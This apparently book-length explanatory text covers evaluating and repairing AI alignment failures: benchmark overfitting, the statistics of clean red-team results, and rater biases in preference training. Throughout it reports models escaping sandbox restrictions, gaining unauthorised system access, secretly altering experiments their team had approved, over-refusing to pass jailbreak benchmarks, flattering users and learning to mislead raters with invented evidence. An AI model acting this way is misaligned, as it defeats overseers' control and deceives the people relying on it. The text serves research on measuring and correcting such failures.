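The team has to judge whether the failure is the whole problem or one example of a broader problem. If the refund assistant has learned the wrong refund period for headphones, say sixty days, the shop can fix that by training it on headphone questions. If the assistant gives way whenever a customer sounds upset, the kettle complaint is just one example, and training on kettle complaints will mostly improve how it handles those. The two cases can look identical in a list of failed prompts.

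### Optimising one benchmark or several

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured how narrow a repair can be. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods that targeted one kind of failure at a time in small open models. The agents knew which public benchmarks they were working on and saw the scores, but never saw the test items.

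One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read, and received scores from a single benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second. Repeated feedback from the score was enough to produce a repair that fitted one benchmark, even though no test prompt had been used in training.

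The same thing happened with jailbreaks. Each of three teams made progress on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero. Some of the progress came from refusing more requests. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for over-refusal closed 80% of the gap, while methods that passed closed 29%. In the worst case, the model agreed to only 6% of harmless requests. Like the refund assistant that will not discuss refunds, this over-refusal is an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

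Results were much better when the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. With this setup, the top-scoring method for each of the ten kinds of failure they studied also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for. Using several benchmarks makes a general repair more likely, provided they really differ from one another.

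Even then, the last gains on the benchmark may be worth little. For two kinds of failure, the researchers took methods from different places in the ranking and had an AI auditor test them in fresh scenarios, scoring the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The middle method did about as well as the top one in the audit, despite its lower benchmark score. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question, since they audited only four methods for each failure and the small models may have had no room left to improve. Still, the result suggests that a team should run a fresh audit before working on the same suite for another month.

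### Repairs based on real incidents

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a more favourable account of improving a model against tests built from its failures. The model could work unattended for very long periods, and during limited use inside the company it did things that the existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but it got around the restrictions on its working environment and published them on a public code site. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from such incidents, and found that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behaviour once it was back in use.

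OpenAI's tests came from a different source than Anthropic's, which may explain why the results look opposite. Anthropic's honeypots were fictional dilemmas that few users would ever create, whereas OpenAI's incidents came from the kind of work the model was about to resume. A repair that works only in situations close to the tested ones can still be valuable if deployment consists largely of such situations.

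OpenAI also seems to have fixed a cause of failure. It noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, so it trained the new model to remember them. The model then stayed within its instructions for longer. This training is closer to Anthropic's advice data than to its first 10,000 transcripts, which only showed the right choice repeatedly.

OpenAI also made other changes at the same time. It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and restored only limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged what they missed to be of low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. But these results reflect all the changes together, and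 OpenAI gives no failure rates for the model with and without the evaluation-driven training. The report is therefore good evidence that incidents are a valuable source of tests, but much weaker evidence that a better score on those tests made deployment safer.

Anthropic later kept repair and measurement further apart when it used incidents. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a search for causes in the training environments, the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning. To test this suspected cause, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn reward, then placed it in simulations that drew on real incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other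 simulated systems. The same model before this training and several released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic used the incident simulations to measure misbehaviour and made its repairs in the training environments. During a freeze of about a month that spring, it had flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix, and it reinstated them only after fixing them.

### What a clean result proves

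Suppose a suite finds no failures at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities: the model causes harm on a fraction p of prompts, or on half that fraction. If prompts are independent draws, a model with harm rate p passes one prompt with probability 1 − p and passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing the probability of a clean result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate gives the likelihood ratio:

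Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds on the higher rate by Λ gives the updated odds. A value of 1 is no evidence either way, and a value near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate. The results below are for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public suite.

| | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | 0.5% | 59% |
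| Chance of a clean result at the lower rate | 7.4% | 77% |
| Likelihood ratio Λ | 0.073 | 0.77 |
| Odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| Prompts needed for a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 |

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would, after a clean run, lower the probability of the 1% rate from 50% to about 7%. The same result would lower the probability of the 0.1% rate only from 50% to 44%, so the suite is useful for common harms but nearly useless for rare ones.

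When p is small, the logarithm of Λ is roughly −np/2, so a harm ten times rarer requires ten times as many prompts. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in belief a single result can produce within a given testing budget. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below that rate, developers should stop enlarging the suite and rely on other kinds of evidence.

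Evaluators can use the same arithmetic to avoid overreacting to a single failure. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five of 520 prompts, so only one failure is still evidence for the lower rate, by a factor of nearly seven. That failure does prove that the model can produce the harm, a possibility that no number of passes can rule out.

All of this assumes that the prompts are independent, but they rarely are. If a suite has 25 prompts from each template and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 3.4, so the 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that the prompts in widely used jailbreak datasets are highly repetitive.

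The prompts must also represent what the model will face after release. Kaur compared two public suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that suite prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The suites may still resemble what attackers write, since the queries came from ordinary use. But for a shop that worries about ordinary customers, a clean result on a public jailbreak suite sets no upper limit on how often the model will fail with them.

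### Why training on the prompts removes the evidence

Passing a red-team suite is evidence that a model is safe because an unsafe model would probably have failed at least one prompt. Once a developer has trained the model on those prompts, that is no longer true. The model can pass all of them because it has become safer or because it has learned those particular prompts, and evaluators can't tell which from the results.

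Even a modest chance that a model has learned the test makes a clean result much weaker evidence of a low harm rate. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the model has learned to pass all of the same 520 prompts regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. The chance of a clean result is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.005, or about 0.20, at a harm rate of 1%, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.074, or about 0.26, at a rate of 0.5%. The clean result now favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, down from 13.7.

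Adding prompts makes this worse if the model has learned those too. Only a model that had learned the suite would be likely to pass 5,200 prompts, so both probabilities are almost exactly 0.2 and the result is no evidence at all. Kaur makes a related point about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour for it. One decision by the model then determines every answer, so extra prompts cannot add the information that independent trials would.

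If the refund shop trains its assistant on the twelve failures, reruns the 400 prompts and sees no failures, it will have learned almost nothing about how often the assistant invents rules for customers. The assistant had already passed 388 of those prompts before the repair, so it was likely to pass them again, and it had just practised the other twelve. The formula could easily mislead the shop here, because it would give an assistant that still failed 3% of the time only about a five in a million chance of a clean run. The rerun is still worth doing because it would reveal a repair that did not work or that broke something else.

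### Fixed suites and adaptive testing

Adaptive testing finds failures that fixed suites miss. In tests of two recent Claude models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that fixed jailbreak attempts succeeded less than 0.2% of the time, while attempts that adapted to the model's answers succeeded about 5% to 9% of the time.

Most published suites also cover a fixed set of risks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks their designers defined in advance. Of the 210, 33 search for new instances of a known kind of risk, and two look for risks nobody had foreseen.

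A more open search can turn up new kinds of failure after a team has repaired the old ones. Once Anthropic's models had largely stopped failing the blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They invented new workplace situations, ran them with an automated auditor, read the transcripts and revised the situations. In one, a research agent has objected to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Claude Opus 4.5, whose blackmail rate is zero, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so secretly in 11 of 20. These rates do not estimate how often models do this in real use, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and shaped the situations around particular models. They also warn that 20 runs cannot rank one model against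 another.

Adaptive attempts also have to be counted differently. A tester who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has run one trial in Kaur's terms, because the attempts are not independent. One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine, and a fixed suite would need about 4,400 prompts to match that for a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A tester's success rate alone therefore does not show how strong the evidence from a failure is. The team has to know how often the same campaign succeeds against a model with the fault and against one without it. To measure the rate for a model with the fault, the shop can keep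 the old version of its assistant and give it to the testers as well.

A fixed suite is still better for comparing versions because every version faces the same prompts, while an adaptive campaign varies from run to run. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend using both, along with attacks kept out of development and checks on harmless tasks. The team in this section can use adaptive testing to find new failures, and then has to decide which of them to train on.

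### Dividing failures between repair and measurement

It is better to put whole families of failures into either training or testing. A family is all the failures that seem to have the same cause, whatever their wording or subject. The simplest method, training on half the failing prompts and testing on the other half, tends to put near-copies on both sides. If the shop trains on the kettle complaint and tests on the raincoat one, it learns very little from a better score.

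The following procedure combines the arithmetic above with practices from Anthropic and from Chen and colleagues. No experiment has compared the whole procedure with the alternatives.

1. **Group the failures before training on any of them.** For each one, write down a suspected cause and test it by changing one detail at a time. If the assistant still promises a refund when the kettle becomes a raincoat, but stops when the customer no longer mentions being short of money, the product is not the cause. Suppose the shop's twelve failures fall into three families: six involve hardship, four involve a customer who says that an employee already promised a refund, and two involve a misquoted rule.

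2. **Repair dangerous families at once.** No measurement is worth releasing a model with a known serious fault. For the remaining families, draw lots to decide which to repair and which to reserve, since people will otherwise be tempted to reserve the ones they expect the model to pass. Here the shop repairs hardship and misquoted rules and reserves the claimed promises. Until it repairs those as well, it can have an employee approve any refund in such a conversation.

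3. **Give each repaired family its own check.** Chen and colleagues required their held-out benchmarks to involve the same mechanism as the training target but to come from a different distribution, meaning new scenarios, a new subject area or a new format. If the shop trains on short chats about household goods, it can check the repair on long email exchanges about clothes in which the customer also pleads hardship.

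4. **Keep the whole reserved family out of training.** That includes paraphrases, and synthetic data from the generator that wrote the reserved prompts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that when training examples and honeypots come from the same process, the model may learn to recognise tests.

5. **Repair the cause where possible, and choose between repairs with the checks.** A check is partly used up once it has influenced that choice. Chen and colleagues accepted this: they chose among their leading methods with the held-out benchmark and kept a separate audit on which they chose nothing. The shop should do the same with its reserved family and run it only on the version it intends to release. It should also run ordinary customer requests throughout, to catch an assistant that has merely started refusing.

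The results can then separate cases that a single score would combine. If the assistant passes the repaired prompts but fails their check, it has learned those specific prompts. If it passes the check but still fails the reserved family, the repair fixed the cause it targeted but did not carry over to the other family. That does not make the repair a failure, since a fix for one mechanism often has no effect on another. If the assistant also improves on the reserved family, which nobody trained it on, the shop has some evidence of a more general change.

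A reserved family can be small. If the assistant fails 20% of claimed-promise prompts, 20 clean results on fresh ones are enough to shift the odds tenfold towards a rate of 10% or less, provided the prompts are not near-copies of each other. A rate of 1% would need 458, far more than here, where the shop already knows the assistant is weak. Four failing prompts are too few, so the shop will have to write more.

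The procedure has drawbacks. The shop releases an assistant with a known but minor fault and pays an employee to cover for it. Grouping failures by cause also takes judgement, and a wrong guess puts the same weakness in both the repaired and the reserved groups. A team with only three or four incidents may not be able to reserve any of them, and then the honest course is to repair them all and look for new failures to measure with. Reserved families should eventually be repaired too. After the release decision, the shop can move the claimed promises into training and reserve a family that adaptive testing has since found.

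Finally, someone has to check that the separation held. Redwood Research reports that a technical error by Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and that the error had also affected two earlier models before anyone noticed it. A check of 100 random episodes would have had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing a leak of that size. An earlier leak affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, and a sample of 100 would probably have missed it. For a reserved family, a few dozen stray copies in the training data could be enough to spoil the measurement, so the team should search all of the data for them.

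## Human ratings: the habits of raters and the models trained on them

A developer that keeps failing prompts out of training still can't keep out its raters' habits, because the raters' judgements are the training data. The refund shop's raters, for example, can teach the assistant to sound warm whether or not it gets the policy right. This can happen even if nobody outside the rating team sees the questions.

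Ratings become formulaic when raters keep rewarding the same cues, which are surface features they can see at a glance and treat as signs of quality.

### Why raters rely on cues

A rater can tell immediately which of two replies is longer and which sounds kinder, but needs more time to find out which is correct. Many claims in an ordinary chatbot answer take longer to check than to read.

Public voting makes the problem worse. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's arena, which compares unnamed models as Chatbot Arena does. Visitors need no account and are not paid. They can continue the conversation before voting, but *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found that 88.7% of the votes it analysed came after a single question. The arena's operator calls its ranking indicative and does not present it as a formal benchmark.

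*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of written and spoken answers and found that ratings stayed stable as raters got faster with practice, so speed is not necessarily the cause. Listeners were less sensitive to length than readers were, and they explained their choices more by how an answer served the user than by its depth. The cues raters use therefore depend partly on how the developer presents the answers.

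### Length, lists and bold text

Zilinskas and colleagues studied several features of answers in 137,113 French votes on 116 models. They reconstructed the text each voter had seen, then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's odds of winning, controlling for which two models wrote the answers. The figures below show how the odds change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The last column uses a slightly smaller set of votes.

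| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The formatting figures shrink as the calculation includes more features. Long answers tend to have more lists and bold text, so the figure for a feature tested alone also reflects the effects of the others. In the last column, the effect of lists is too small to distinguish from zero. Bold text still raises the odds of winning by 11%, but that only lifts an evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%.

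Extra length mattered most among the shorter answers, where an increase of one standard deviation raised the odds by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among the longer ones. The vocabulary measure counts distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, so length barely affects it. Its effect was one of the steadiest in the study, but may reflect technical terms that suit the topic as well as raters' preference for varied prose.

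Bold text also had less effect in longer conversations. It raised the odds by 15.8% when the voter had asked one question and by 3.1% when the voter had asked more. Perhaps voters who stay longer pay less attention to formatting. But voters choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

### Confidence and agreement with the rater

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that raters noticed fewer factual errors when a model wrote assertively. Technical language may work in a similar way by suggesting expertise. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a public collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list or similar structure, the figure was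 65.5%.

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the rater. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval", according to a definition quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Such a model might praise a bad idea because the user seems attached to it.

Paid raters do not always prefer flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people pairs of answers that differed mainly in how much they flattered the user, and they chose the more flattering answer only about half the time. However, the researchers had generated the opinions in these questions, so the raters were reading flattery addressed to someone else. A ChatGPT user who clicks a thumbs-up is usually judging an answer to their own question, and may react differently.

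### Familiar wording

Raters also seem to favour wording that resembles what they have read before. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research showing that people tend to like familiar things and to find easily read text more truthful.

Zhang and colleagues model the rating of an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

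Here r_true is how well the answer does the task, and ε is noise. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model, a pretrained model without preference training, would write that answer. A base model has learned to predict text, so it gives typical wording a high probability. The weight α is how much raters reward typical wording, and it is zero if they have no such bias.

To estimate α, the researchers needed answers that were equally good but differed in how typical they were. They used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately, and formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Then they checked whether people had rated the more typical answer as more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using the base model Llama 3.1 405B and at 0.65 using the base model GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of about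 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

This is good evidence that raters favor typical text even when it is no more correct. It's weaker evidence of a bias, because typical answers may also be clearer, and clarity is part of helpfulness. Matching on correctness doesn't remove that difference. In the study's four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. Those pairs were not matched on correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset.

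Training can turn a mild preference for typical text into a strong one. Suppose a developer trains a model on these ratings with a KL penalty of strength β, which discourages the model from moving away from the base model. The best possible model then writes an answer with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters think two replies are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. If the base model writes one reply 60% of the time and the other 40%, the trained model writes the first 69% of the time with γ = 2, 88% with γ = 5, and 98% with γ = 10. At γ = 10, the less common reply has nearly disappeared.

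The size of the effect in real training is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimate can't be used in it directly. Still, the formula shows that a better reward model would not help, because even one that predicted the ratings perfectly would reproduce α.

Other work suggests that some kinds of training need not reduce variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same prompt match. On survey questions, three of their four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming tasks, some models were more varied than people. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved models towards the human level of variety, whether they started above or below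 it. However, this fine-tuning trained models to imitate human answers, and Skobelev and colleagues say that the narrowing caused by preference data persists as developers collect more of it.

### What reward models do with these habits

A reward model learns only from which answer won, without the rater's reasons. If lists often appear in winning answers, the model may score lists highly even where they add nothing.

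Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to exaggerate the feature. A second rewrite then removed the exaggeration. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because both rewrites have any side effects of machine rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority view. They then had seven models, which they call preference models, judge the same pairs. Four were reward models and three were general models acting as judges.

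The preference models opposed the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin flip. That is a poor result for models that stand in for people, though it is not an error rate for ordinary answers, because the pairs were designed to expose weaknesses.

The disagreement varied by feature. Reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, but in only about 15% of the structure pairs, because people liked the structured answers too. On flattery, the reward models' choices were similar to people's, but the general models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time. Across the five features, a strong reward model tended to choose answers that had the feature (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly tended to avoid them (−0.12).

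Jargon shows how this can happen. In the training data, raters chose the answer with jargon only slightly more than half the time, and often for other reasons, since jargon tends to appear in detailed answers by capable models. When the controlled pairs removed those advantages, people no longer favoured jargon, but the reward models still did. The test covered only single questions in English, with 100 pairs per feature, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction.

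### Instructions, rubrics and suggested answers

Some of the formula comes from the developer, who tells raters what to look at, and raters mostly comply. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked their participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of answers. This instruction is reasonable, but it may explain part of the strong human preference for structured answers.

A rubric goes further by listing criteria and the points each one earns. This makes scores easier to audit, but a rubric can leave out what experts value. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers scored answers with expert-written rubrics and, separately, chose the better of two answers. The rankings from their choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908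 with the intended order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation for rubric scores was 0.150, and rubric scoring took more than twice as long.

This result doesn't show what the lawyers were responding to, though it seems to clearly favor comparison. Yang and colleagues note that raters can agree with one another because they rely on the same surface cues. If the better answers also happened to be longer, for example, lawyers who used length as a shortcut would also have put them in the right order. That shortcut would stop working once a developer trained a model to write at length.

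A known rubric is also easy to satisfy one criterion at a time. If the shop's rubric gives points for apologising and for naming the relevant policy, the assistant can earn them by adding two stock sentences to every reply, even when the customer only asked about opening hours.

Suggestions from a model can influence raters even more directly. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. The annotators read excerpts from community conversations and marked which themes each contained, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others worked without help.

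The annotators' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them, including when the interface labeled the suggestions as AI-generated. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident. Five-way agreement also rose, from 8% to as much as 38%, because everyone had seen the same suggestion. A project manager could easily mistake this rise for a sign of reliable labels.

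The suggestions also made the model that produced them appear to perform better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels by F1, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of all correct labels that it found. The same model scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had helped to produce. Some conclusions changed too. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

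These annotators were identifying themes rather than saying which answer they preferred, and the task was deliberately open to interpretation. Experts or raters with a clearer task might be influenced less. Still, a developer who shows raters a draft score or an AI-written critique should expect some of the same effect and compare the results with those from a group that sees neither.

### How a small habit grows

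The formula for typical wording also applies to other cues. Suppose a fifth of the shop assistant's replies open with an apology, and raters choose the apologetic reply in 55% of comparisons where the replies are otherwise equal. This is close to the preference for jargon in the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined. Suppose also that the reward model learns this preference exactly, without exaggerating it. If nothing else distinguishes the replies, the share of apologetic ones after full training depends on the strength of the KL penalty:

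| KL penalty β | Replies that open with an apology |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

Raters who only slightly prefer apologies can thus end up with an assistant that apologises almost every time. This can happen without a serious error by any rater or in the reward model, because optimisation repeatedly reinforces the small advantage that apologetic responses have.

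The next round of ratings may not correct this. Once 93% of replies open with an apology, two replies drawn at random will both open with one about 86% of the time, and those comparisons can't show whether customers would prefer replies without it. Raters then choose based on some other difference, perhaps length, and the next reward model learns that preference. To find out whether the apologies help, a developer has to deliberately create replies without them.

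Many developers now use models as judges in place of some raters. This could reinforce the habits that models learn as writers if training also gives them the same tastes as judges. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models at each stage of training, both as writers of stories and as judges of them. The models' stories became more predictable with training. Their surprisal per token, measured by a model from the other family, fell by about 7% to 9% in one family and 24% to 25% in the other. The models' preference for predictable stories when judging hardly grew. The data are consistent with a shift of at most about 5 percentage points on the pairs that differed most.

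Training did make the judges worse in other ways, by making them more sensitive to length and to the order in which they saw the stories. When asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic check that the untrained ones had passed, and one preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. All the judges passed when asked which story was "better". With these small models, the wording of the question was a bigger risk than a shared preference for familiar text.

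### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

A model that learns in training to hide its errors from raters is a more serious problem than one that apologises too much. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test for this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward model built from people's ratings.

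People had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers about a long reading passage or its solutions to programming problems were correct. RLHF made the models more convincing without improving their performance on the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. On the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and sometimes invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that passed the simple tests a hurried person would try but failed more thorough ones.

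Nobody had asked the models to deceive. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, both get the same reward, and the wrong one may be easier to learn. The experiment used small models that are now old, and raters with more time or better tools would have caught more errors, so its percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems.

Later work traces some of the problem to the reward models that replace raters. In the answer pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built, people were far less likely than reward models to favor vague answers. Vague claims are hard to prove wrong, which may be why they go unpenalized in the training data. A model trained against such a reward could learn to avoid claims that a rater could check. The shop's assistant might then tell a customer that it will "look into the options available", which breaks no rule but gives the customer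 no useful information.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so these ratings can supply far more feedback than a paid team, and they come from the people the product is meant to serve. But they record only how a user felt at that moment.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

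The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI called this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it concluded that its changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and users liked the new version. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's human testers concentrated on tone and style and had no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some of them reported that the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI weighed these reports against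 the favourable A/B results and released the update.

The A/B tests were unlikely to catch this problem because OpenAI relied partly on users' immediate approval both to train the model and to test it. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on both. The testers' impressions were much less precise, but they were better evidence of this problem because the testers were asking a different question.

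OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later added that it had paid too little attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where flattery can do the most harm.

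OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible but not an experimental result, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with and without the click-based reward. Even so, the incident is strong evidence that a model can get good ratings from real users and still have a serious fault. The fault became obvious within days, once people used the model for their own problems and compared their experiences.

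### The Llama 4 version for arena voters

In a more deliberate case the same month, a Llama 4 variant that Meta had customised for human preference ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. It was listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a name close to that of the Llama 4 Maverick that developers could download.

On 8 April, the arena's operator said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The operator released more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that the public could see what voters had preferred. The winning answers were often long, chatty and full of emoji. The operator also changed its rules and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it placed around 32nd.

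The drop of about thirty places is far more than luck could explain, so some of it must come from features that voters liked in the experimental version and that Meta did not put in its product. Style doesn't account for the whole drop, however. The two versions may have differed in ways that Meta did not describe, and Meta had tested many private variants, so luck and selection also contributed.

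Meta deliberately optimised for the measure, while OpenAI thought it was improving its product. The arena could correct the Llama 4 ranking by adding the version Meta had released. OpenAI had a harder problem, because the model that pleased its raters was the one its users had.

### When a cue is a sign of quality

Raters are often right to use cues. Numbered steps help a customer follow a repair, and a longer reply may contain something the shorter one left out. On the French arena, models that used more bold text, lists and headings tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that formatting may sway voters whatever the content, but stronger models may also organise their answers better. Votes alone can't show how much each contributes. Measuring that would take an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

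Voters also seem to reward formatting more when it is useful. In a rough breakdown by task, bold text raised the odds of winning by 34.7% for summaries and 38.9% for advice, where it can help a reader find the main point. For translations, where bold text has little use, the estimate was −11.8%, but the uncertainty range included no effect.

Some cues also look weak on their own. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that in a well-known set of preference ratings published by Anthropic, single features such as length had weak effects, although combinations did influence the reward models. Giving the models explicit information about length, refusals, toxicity and relevance to the prompt improved their predictions from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the French data, adding length and language to a calculation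 that already included formatting raised the share of votes it classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%.

These results are a good reason not to dismiss ratings as just reactions to style. They are less reassuring about training, because the rated answers came from models that had not been optimised for the cue. In the apology example, a 55% preference would barely help predict a single vote, but it was enough to change most of the assistant's replies.

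A cue that accompanies quality today can also stop indicating it once a model learns to produce the cue without improving the reply. The shop can catch this by checking its top-scoring replies against the refund policy after each round of training. If the replies have become longer and warmer but are not correct more often, length and warmth are no longer good signs of correctness.

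## Correcting rating habits without creating new ones

A developer whose raters favour long, warm replies can adjust the votes afterwards, correct the reward model, or change how people give ratings. Each of these can help, but each can also remove something that raters were right to value, or leave the model able to get high ratings in some other way. The usual tests often miss both problems.

### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

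In the Bradley-Terry model behind Chatbot Arena and similar rankings, competitors A and B have strengths s_A and s_B, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The difference in strength is therefore the logarithm of A's odds of winning. To control for style, an analyst adds a term for each feature:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + θ_L ΔL + θ_F ΔF)

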